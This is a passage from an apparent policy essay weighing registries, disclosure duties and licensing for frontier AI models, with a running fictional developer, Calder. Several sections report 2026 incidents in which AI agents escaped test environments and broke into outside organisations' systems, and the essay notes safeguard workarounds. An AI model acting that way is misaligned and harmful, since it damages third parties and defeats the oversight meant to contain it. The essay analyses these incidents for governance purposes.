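China's pass marks for chatbots are a partial counterexample. They suggest that a government can write a numerical standard when it knows which answers it wants. Scoring how much a model would help a skilled attacker is much harder, because the result also depends on the attacker.

The events of summer 2026 also support the view that testing is immature. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. But these incidents are also a problem for McKernon and colleagues' position, because a form due at public release would have come too late. In 2024 they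 acknowledged that a model could cause harm during testing, but they left earlier oversight for the long term because it would need much more government capacity.

Some safety practices are also more mature than others. McKernon and colleagues count laboratory cybersecurity among the undeveloped fields, yet they suggest that governments look to ISO/IEC 27001, an international information security standard, when protecting the registry itself. If that standard is a reasonable starting point for a government database of secrets, it could be a reasonable minimum for a company that stores model weights, even if the weights eventually need stronger protection.

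In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) agree that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators know less than developers, but they reach a different conclusion. They think a regulator can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate more easily than it can write detailed rules in advance. They would therefore have regulators hold developers to broad principles now, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, supervise developers closely, and make the rules more specific with experience. They think developers are best placed to invent safety practices but need outside pressure because their interests differ from the public's. If governments wait for mature standards before requiring anything, they may wait a long time, because nobody will have had to produce them.

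This answers the objection to mandatory standards well, though Schuett and colleagues concede that principles give companies less certainty than rules and cost more to enforce. It answers the objection to licences less well. Under a broad duty, Calder can release its model and argue later about whether its precautions were good enough. A licensing officer must decide before release, and if the only test is whether the model is "safe and secure", Calder can't know what to prepare and the officer can justify almost any decision. Immature standards are therefore a better reason to postpone licensing than to postpone every duty to act safely.

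### Who reads the entries, and what can they do?

If nobody knows how to interpret a safety test, the result is not much use in a registry either. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that many objections to licensing also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. It summarises work by Guha and colleagues, including Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal. They argue that a law may demand information nobody can collect, and that an agency needs technical experts to decide what to ask for and to verify the answers. They also warn that registration might undermine independent evaluation even while giving the government more information.

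Guha and colleagues want regulators to ask first whether complying with a rule would reduce the harm it targets. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots gave students advice on how to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found much the same advice on Wikipedia, so they doubted that regulating language models was the best way to stop bioweapons and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more. Their comparison used the chatbots of 2023, and the result may differ for later models. Officials would need evaluation results to find out, and a registry could collect them. This is an argument for disclosure even if the original worry was exaggerated.

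Suppose an official reads that Calder's model finds more software flaws than its predecessor. To use this information, she needs to know how hard Calder's testers tried and whether a rival's similar score means the same thing. Few governments have enough people who can answer such questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

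Even if she understands the entry, she needs some other legal power to act on it. Hadfield and colleagues point out that existing laws already prohibit many of the most worrying uses of these models, and that a registry would help officials enforce export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. But she can't use these laws if Calder hasn't broken them, so she would need the registry to come with a stop power like the one Hadfield proposed in 2026.

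Confidentiality makes the shortage of expert readers worse, because it excludes the academics, auditors and customers who might notice an error. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* recommends public disclosure modelled on American securities law, under which listed companies report every year, every quarter and after important events. Auditors and banks can then check the facts and use them. The essay also says that listed companies currently disclose only platitudes, so publication helps only if the law requires answers to specific questions.

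A closed registry could also mislead customers. McKernon and colleagues suggest a logo that developers could display to show that they had registered a model, and at one point call it a "stamp of approval". Customers may take the logo to mean that officials have found the model safe, when the developer has only submitted a form.

Public disclosure can be just as uninformative. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* explains that the summary must cover twelve kinds of information but need only be "high-level", and that the law does not define how much detail this requires. A company worried about trade secrets can therefore disclose very little. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a good list of datasets would not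 make companies accountable, because it leaves out the practices, standards and reasons that shaped their systems.

### Do developers comply?

The best evidence comes from the EU, which also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission supplied a template for the summary. In January 2026 Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* reported that OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral had all released models since the duty took effect without publishing a summary.

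In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked at training data summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They found none to grade from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and graded five from other developers. Four passed, including Hugging Face's summary and the one for Swiss AI's Apertus model, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Companies had said that their sources were technically difficult to trace, but Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small research teams had published adequate summaries.

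Five summaries are a small sample, mostly from open-source projects that already favour openness, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. The episode shows only that large developers may ignore a disclosure duty while nobody enforces it. These companies also had a particular reason to stay silent, since a summary could help copyright holders to sue them. A confidential registry would weaken that motive, though McKernon and colleagues acknowledge other motives for silence. But outsiders noticed the missing summaries only because they were supposed to be public. In a closed registry, they could see that a company had registered but not whether its entry was any good.

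The Commission used its new powers within weeks of getting them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

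The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, it asked how they protected their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored use after release. It did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

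The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. They had to explain how they complied with the EU's copyright rules and, according to the Mondaq briefing, supply the missing summaries. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It noted that the requests alone did not establish any breach.

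The replies suggest that companies respond when a regulator can fine them, though they do not show that the answers were accurate or complete. They also suggest that a disclosure duty needs staff who notice gaps and have the power to follow them up. Virkkunen told reporters that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, but the AI Act still leaves that decision to the company.

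## What is the case for licensing?

A licence would move the decision that Virkkunen described from the company to an authority. Anderljung and colleagues set out the argument for this in 2023. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One author, Gillian Hadfield, also proposed a national registry that year. The authors did not necessarily all endorse every claim in the paper.

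### Why a penalty may come too late

Regulators ordinarily punish a company after it breaks a rule. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that this is enough for frontier models. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer neither expected nor noticed, and hostile users keep finding ways around its safeguards. Copies can also spread quickly if the developer publishes the model, someone steals it or a rival reproduces it. Fining the developer would not stop a criminal group from using a copy it already has.

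An October 2026 essay in Common Dreams adds a financial argument. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The essay argues that this privilege makes sense only if companies can insure against the harm they cause or pay for it afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe.

Suppose that Calder, the fictional developer, is worth $3 billion, and that releasing its model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But Calder can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss from fines and lawsuits is at most $3 million. If precautions that removed the risk cost $50 million, the public would want Calder to take them, but its shareholders would save money by skipping them. Raising the fine wouldn't change this, because Calder couldn't pay it. A licensing authority could require the precautions before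 release.

The argument depends heavily on the probability of harm. If it is 1 in a million, the expected damage falls to $1 million and the same precautions cost fifty times what they save. Anderljung and colleagues accept this limit and would license only the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and other regulation looks inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

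It is debatable whether models now meet that condition. AI agents have since broken into other companies' systems, but according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading laboratories have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. There is also little evidence yet on whether other regulation is inadequate, because the EU has been able to enforce its rules for these models only since August 2026.

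### A licence to deploy and a licence to develop

Calder's licence in the earlier example was a licence to deploy, which Anderljung and colleagues compare to a drug approval. They sketch how the permitted release might depend on the assessed risk. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions would need no special restrictions. If an assistant reads and summarises scientific research as well as a person, assessors might find no severe danger but remain unsure what users could add to it. Its developer could release it but would monitor it closely for perhaps a year. An assistant that helps design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might need identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. An official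 would find the first and last cases easy, but most applications would probably fall between them, where the decision depends on how far she trusts the safeguards.

Anderljung and colleagues think a deployment licence may not be enough on its own if models could cause large-scale harm. Someone can steal a model before its release. Developers also use unreleased models internally and let contractors test them, so a model may affect the outside world well before its launch. Some models may never go on general release, because the developer uses them to invent products and sells those instead.

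A development licence would cover this earlier period. It could require Calder to protect against theft, assess risks, and keep registers of risks and incidents. The authority would also learn about new models sooner. Since these requirements could heavily burden newcomers, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise smaller developers' compliance.

### The 2023 framework

On 8 September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released a framework that combined registration with licensing, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of that year.

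The outline from Senator Blumenthal's office would have covered general-purpose models like GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body that issued the licences could also have audited applicants.

The framework also emphasized public information much more than the registry proposals of Hadfield and McKernon did. The oversight body would have kept a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models and learn of serious incidents. Developers would have told users and business customers about their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and would have given independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate performance. But the outline doesn't cover how much of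 a licence application would have gone into the public database.

The outline also doesn't specify what the licence would have permitted. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, a supportive commentary from the Center for AI Policy, interprets it as requiring companies to have a licence when developing models like GPT-4. It is unclear from the outline whether they would need one before training or only before release. The outline's conditions also concern a company's procedures more than the danger of any particular model. A company could have had all four programmes and still built something dangerous, and the outline doesn't make clear whether the oversight body could then have refused a licence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that licensing AI companies properly would first require defining the key elements.

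### The 2025 bill

The senators' next proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, was more precise but in one respect much weaker. The bill, which they introduced in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy.

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Unlike New York's Act, the bill has no revenue threshold and no exemption for universities. A company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run.

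Each developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over on request whatever the programme needed, which could include the system's code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing both. The bill defines deployment as giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to the system, so publishing the weights would count. The penalty for violating either the duties or the ban would be at least $1 million a day.

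The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. It would test systems for the likelihood of incidents such as loss of human control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, or deception of the system's operators. Some of the testing would be classified, and testers would have to use jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) at least as strong as those they expected from real attackers. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks.

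Under the four questions, the bill creates a filing condition, though a very demanding one. It sets no pass mark for these tests, has no clause that lets the department refuse a release because of a bad result, and does not require the developer to adopt the precautions the department recommends. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals", but the text provides for no approval.

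Calder's model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would be covered. Calder would enter the programme, hand over the weights if the department asked for them and wait for the report. Even if government testers confirmed that the model was unusually good at finding software flaws, Calder could still release it on 1 May. If Calder stayed out of the programme and released the model anyway, a year of the minimum fine would come to $365 million, a thousand times what New York's daily charges would total over the same period. That is about 61 per cent of Calder's $600 million turnover, but less than 2 per cent of turnover for a company with $20 billion.

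Two gaps in the text might still give the department some control over releases. The bill doesn't define "participate", and it sets no deadline for the tests. If the department decided that a developer counts as participating only once testing is complete, a slow test could delay a model's release for months. The department could also keep asking for more material. The developer would probably have to go to court to find out whether it was complying.

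Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, concludes that the bill gives the department no power of regulatory oversight but amounts to a regulatory scheme in practice, and predicts that active regulation would follow. The bill prepares for this by requiring the department, within 360 days of enactment, to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight that includes licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. McKernon and colleagues advised a similar order, with information first and licences later, but under the bill the government would gather the information by testing models itself.

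In September 2026 the senators pressed for a vote. In a letter to congressional leaders, they cited that summer's hacking by AI agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections. Unless the bill passes before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

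### Which licence would have applied in time?

The summer's incidents, in which two developers' models broke into outside systems during evaluations, suggest that a licence would need to cover testing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of the two models involved in the first incident was an internal prototype. In the other developer's case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

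A deployment licence would not have applied to the unreleased prototype. A licence to sell the models that had already reached customers would not necessarily have governed how the company tested them internally. Deployment licensing could increase the danger from internal testing, because developers would have to run more tests of hacking ability to support their applications, and such tests can require turning safeguards off. The developer in the first incident had deliberately left some safeguards off for its evaluation.

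The 2025 bill has a similar gap. A developer's duties would begin when it took steps to start training, but the ban would cover only release outside the developer's custody. The department might have asked for the prototype before the incident, but the bill would not have required the company to get permission before testing it.

A development licence would have been in force in time, but would have helped only with the right conditions. The measures that Anderljung and colleagues suggest for such a licence include security against theft, which mostly means keeping intruders out, whereas the developers in these incidents needed to stop an agent from getting out. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that evaluations should be safe to perform, for example in a closed environment. A regulator could make this a licence condition by requiring an independent check that the test environment has no route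 to the internet. Such a check might have caught the misconfigured connection, but it would be less reliable against an agent that finds an escape route its developers don't know about.

The incidents therefore support regulating development more than they support requiring a licence to release a model. They don't show that developers should need a licence, since a law could instead require secure test environments and punish developers that fail to provide them. The case for a licence is stronger if a single escape could do irreparable damage, though none of these escapes did.

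### Cost and delay

In June 2026 the United States gave a rough demonstration of how disruptive a government veto over a model can be. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after their release. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) says the government acted because a partner company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. The department let selected organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

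Anthropic called the workarounds simple and said other public models had similar ones. If so, customers lost access to both models for more than two weeks over a weakness similar to those in models that were still available. OpenAI, which had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, said such a process should not become the long-term default.

Supporters could reply that this was a poor version of licensing. Export controls let officials act without a published safety standard for models or a deadline for deciding, and a licensing law could set both. But a law would not guarantee a quick decision, and the 2025 bill gives the department no deadline. A delay can reduce safety as well as cost money. Keeping Calder's model off the market would keep it from defenders as well as attackers, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model's ability to find software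 flaws may help defenders more, if they can use it to find and repair the flaws first.

The Common Dreams essay replies that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. These examples show that an industry can survive licensing, but they don't show that licensing suits products that change every few months. Anderljung and colleagues themselves worry that excessive regulation could hold back research on AI safety, and they want governments to keep the burden as small as possible.

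### Large companies, newcomers and capture

Companies that already have large legal and safety teams are best able to meet a licence's requirements. Critics have suspected since 2023 that this is why OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for leading developers, concede that regulation can strengthen established companies even when the regulator is competent.

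By 2026 the largest developers had become less keen on needing government permission. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, who had proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes strong regulation because he says it would bankrupt the industry's leaders. His claim contradicts the 2023 critics' view of who would suffer.

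A high threshold protects most newcomers, because few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. That protection weakens if training gets cheaper and the threshold stays the same. Under the 2025 bill, a small company just above the threshold would also face the same penalty of $1 million a day as a very large one.

Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to use licences against the largest companies. Her National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026 but has not introduced as a bill, would require every AI company to obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new authority would approve smaller ones. A chartered company could own AI systems or the infrastructure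 they run on, but not both. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework and compared it with the terms that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have to meet.

The charter would therefore license both the company and its riskiest products. It addresses the complaint that licensing must favour large companies, but the framework doesn't define "AI company", and a vote in Congress on each large developer would invite heavy lobbying.

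A related worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues think capture is more likely when officials know less than the companies do. They suggest consulting many interest groups, relying on independent experts, rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. The 2023 framework would also have imposed strict conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules help stop officials from favoring companies they hope to work for, but they don't make officials less dependent on developers to explain the technology.

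Politicians can also misuse a licence. The Common Dreams essay favours licensing but warns that an administration must not use it to extract favours such as unrestricted military access to models. The June episode shows how much bargaining power the government can have. According to Outlook Business, when Lutnick lifted the controls he said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releasing the two disputed models and future ones. The promise may have been sensible, but Anthropic made it while the government was blocking its most advanced products. A licensing law would need to limit what officials can ask for.

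### Open weights and developers abroad

A licence has its clearest advantage over later enforcement when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies, so any effective check has to happen before release. The 2025 bill treats open release as deployment for this purpose. Anderljung and colleagues regard open models as an important public good because such models lower costs and let academics study large models. But they compare dangerous capabilities to software flaws, which researchers often keep secret until the affected company has had time to fix them.

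The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are among the best-known critics of licensing, argue that it tries to stop powerful models from spreading, and that this becomes harder to enforce as building a model with given abilities gets cheaper. They would put more effort into defending the systems that attackers target, such as computer networks. They also expect licensing to concentrate the market in a few companies, which would leave society more exposed when one widely used model fails.

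Refusing a licence for one model may delay a capability by a year or two without preventing it. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one or two years. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and an outside group released a similarly capable open model two years later. DeepMind's language model Gopher, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, was ready about seven months after GPT-3's announcement. Delaying a capability achieves little unless hospitals and software companies use the time to repair their systems.

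Rivals in other countries shorten the delay further. A national licence can cover a foreign company that sells in the country, and the 2025 bill's ban applies to any "person" deploying a system in American commerce. But a licence can't stop a foreign laboratory from training a model at home or publishing weights that Americans then download. Opponents add that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them.

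The Common Dreams essay answers that countries solve problems like this through agreements with inspections, as they did for nuclear weapons. It argues that inspectors could monitor AI because the most advanced chips come from a few factories and frontier training needs huge data centres. But after his September summit with President Xi, Trump rejected cooperation on AI beyond a channel for reporting incidents, so no such agreement is close.

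Chinese companies already need what is effectively a licence to offer the public a chatbot, and they have kept developing models under that system, which complicates the objection. But the system concentrates on political content and does not cover internal research, so it is weak evidence of how a country would fare if it licensed the training of its most powerful models.

### Who would examine the models?

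The shortage of qualified officials that hampers a registry would do more harm in a licensing office. A model still reaches customers if nobody reads its disclosure form, but if nobody reads a licence application, either the developer waits or an official approves the model without properly examining it. Such an approval may lead the public to trust the model more than it would have without a licence.

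The 2025 bill gives the Energy Department 90 days to begin testing, but Chemical Facility Security News notes that it provides no new money. Biometric Update points out that the department runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has long experience of national security research. But its testers would still have to be as skilled as the attackers they imitated. Jayapal would fund her new authority through charter fees, which would let its budget grow with the industry but also make it depend on the companies it supervised.

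Another answer is to have private experts do the examining. According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in 2026, would let a Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess developers' practices. It would not require a licence for each model, but it includes an emergency power to suspend development. Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe models, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute over who should run the tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. Licensed assessors would ease the shortage of officials, but the government would still need someone with enough expertise to tell a good assessor from a lenient one.

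Even with better staffing, testing before release would miss some problems. Daniel Ho of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, quoted in Biometric Update, calls such testing important "but not enough". He wants developers to report harmful events after release so that the government can respond. Anderljung and colleagues agree that users discover abilities and failures that developers missed, sometimes years later. They propose that developers repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and tighten a model's restrictions if the result changes. A licensing authority would need those later reports to know when to change a licence's conditions or withdraw the licence.

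## How are the criteria for listing chosen?

Every duty described so far depends on a listing criterion, which lawmakers have to choose before officials have examined the models it will cover. Existing laws and proposals use five kinds of criteria, and many combine several: training compute, tested capability, the developer's size or spending, intended use, and designation by an authority. The choice is limited by when the duty begins. A licence to develop a model needs a criterion that the developer can apply before training, whereas a duty that begins at release can use test results.

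### Training compute

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which roughly tracks the cost of training and, less closely, what the model can do. Its main advantage is that the developer can calculate it in advance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer can usually be sure whether a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. They propose that the developer notify the authority even earlier, when it commits its chips, and again after training, because the early notice can contain little about risk.

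There are two ways to do the calculation. One is the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens, which counts only the parameters active at each step. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than a more detailed calculation. The other multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of capacity in use. Erben and colleagues prefer the chip-based method because it reveals less about the model's design, but they would require both so that officials can compare the results. Companies that rent out chips could also confirm how much computing power a developer used without seeing the model, though it is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand their records.

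When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can give estimates that differ by up to a factor of two. An outsider who put Calder's model at 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP rather than 1.2 × 10^26 would wrongly conclude that it fell below the American threshold of 10^26. The same mistake would make no difference in the EU, where the threshold is 10^25.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model above the European threshold is also only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can contest this presumption with evidence of what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The provider has the best access to that evidence. New York and California allow no such challenge, so a model above 10^26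 FLOP is a frontier model there even if it performs badly.

Neither figure came from research showing that models become dangerous at that point. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mostly treated 10^26 as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. McKernon and colleagues similarly wanted the threshold just above the models of the day, because those had not caused major harm. This would spare their developers retroactive paperwork and let officials see the next generation before it became dangerous.

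In an example from McKernon and colleagues, a developer would register a model that met any one of several thresholds, including 10^26 FLOP, 10^14 tokens of training data and 10^12 active parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would fall below the compute threshold but meet the data threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that the quality of data matters more than its volume and that compute is the better proxy for now.

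### Why compute predicts less than it did

When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, developers used about 99 per cent of a model's training compute for pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of text. They have since put much more compute into post-training, which improves how the model reasons and behaves. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated by mid-2025 that post-training took up 10 to 20 per cent of training compute, and they expected that share to grow. Much of the recent gain in ability came from post-training methods, which can need far less compute than pretraining.

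Models can also improve without further training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering, and it does better on many tasks when given more computing time, which does not add to its training compute. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A developer can also run dozens of small models together on one task, and a threshold applied to each model separately will not capture the combination.

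Ball and Ramakrishnan add that lawmakers will find it increasingly hard to define training compute. A developer may use one model to write the training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or let a model keep learning from its users. In each case, a law could count the compute or exclude it. Two states with the same threshold could choose different rules, so a model could be listed in one and not the other. Every such rule also gives developers a reason to arrange their training around it.

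Erben and colleagues agree that the link between pretraining compute and ability has weakened, but they still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better property of models to use. The two groups disagree about how much to rely on it. Erben and colleagues would use a threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to track a fixed level of ability.

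Those two aims require opposite changes to the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could do what once took 10^26. A regulator worried about that ability would have to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original level, which would also bring in many older models that have been on sale for years without trouble. Following the frontier would instead mean raising the threshold, because the compute in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year.

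Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because they think 10^25 covers too many models. How many is uncertain, and their own forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. McKernon and colleagues knew of no model that had reached 10^26 in 2024, and in July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan could not tell whether o1 or its successor o3 had. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders can't reliably count the models above 10^26.

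### Tested capability

Capability tests fit the purpose of a registry more closely, since officials care about what a model can do, not how much electricity it took to train. McKernon and colleagues want tests to supplement or replace their other thresholds once the tests are good enough. But tests are reliable only when training is complete or nearly so, and only the developer and the people it gives access to can run the more thorough ones.

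A fixed pass mark also becomes outdated quickly. Once most new models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers move on to a harder one. *Key concerns* argues that this turnover, together with the lack of standard methods, leaves companies unable to know their legal position. It therefore proposes adding capability as an optional route to listing alongside compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company has less reason to look for a dangerous ability if finding it puts the company on the list.

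The EU's legal test is relative. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model could fall behind them without becoming any safer. An absolute test, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network, avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which network to use and how much help the model may have.

The United States is trying an absolute test. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the Director of the National Security Agency determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model is covered while it is still in development. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The criterion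 concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful for making a pathogen would not meet it.

The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August 2026 but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that officials would test only American developers' top products. If that is right, someone chooses which models to test before the benchmark is applied, and a cheaper model that would score high might never be tested.

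There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but points out that outsiders can't see where the threshold lies, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests copying export controls. For decades, these set public limits on features such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

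Her suggestion would matter more if listing brought legal duties. Calder knows that its model finds software flaws better than its predecessor did, but it can't compare that result with a secret threshold. Under a voluntary scheme, Calder can ask the government whether the model meets the threshold, or ignore the question. If the scheme were mandatory, Calder could break the law without being able to find out beforehand, unless officials had to answer its question by a deadline.

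### The developer's size or spending

Ball, a policy analyst who co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, would rather list companies. Their illustrative wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Accountants can check past spending without knowing how a model works, and the company knows its budget before it starts training.

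Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on how the United States regulates banks and drug makers. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can judge each drug separately. A bank's products depend on how the bank is run day to day, so regulators supervise the institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are closer to banks. A developer might let a rival state steal a powerful training method, or hire a saboteur, and neither failure is a property of any model. Listing companies rather than models also avoids deciding when an updated model counts as a new one, because a company can report at regular intervals on everything it has.

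American state laws combine a compute threshold for models with a $500 million revenue test for large developers. New York adopted this combination late, when legislators replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster notes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the original version also required a model's training compute to have cost more than $100 million.

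Revenue is easy to check but is a poor guide to what a company is building. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on a frontier model and sold nothing would not count as a large developer, so it would not appear on New York's list. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test avoids both problems, although officials would find planned spending harder to verify than last year's accounts.

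A company might try to stay under a spending limit by dividing itself into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could deal with this because they already treat businesses under common control as a single business in banking and labour law, and because a sudden split would be obvious among the few companies working at the frontier.

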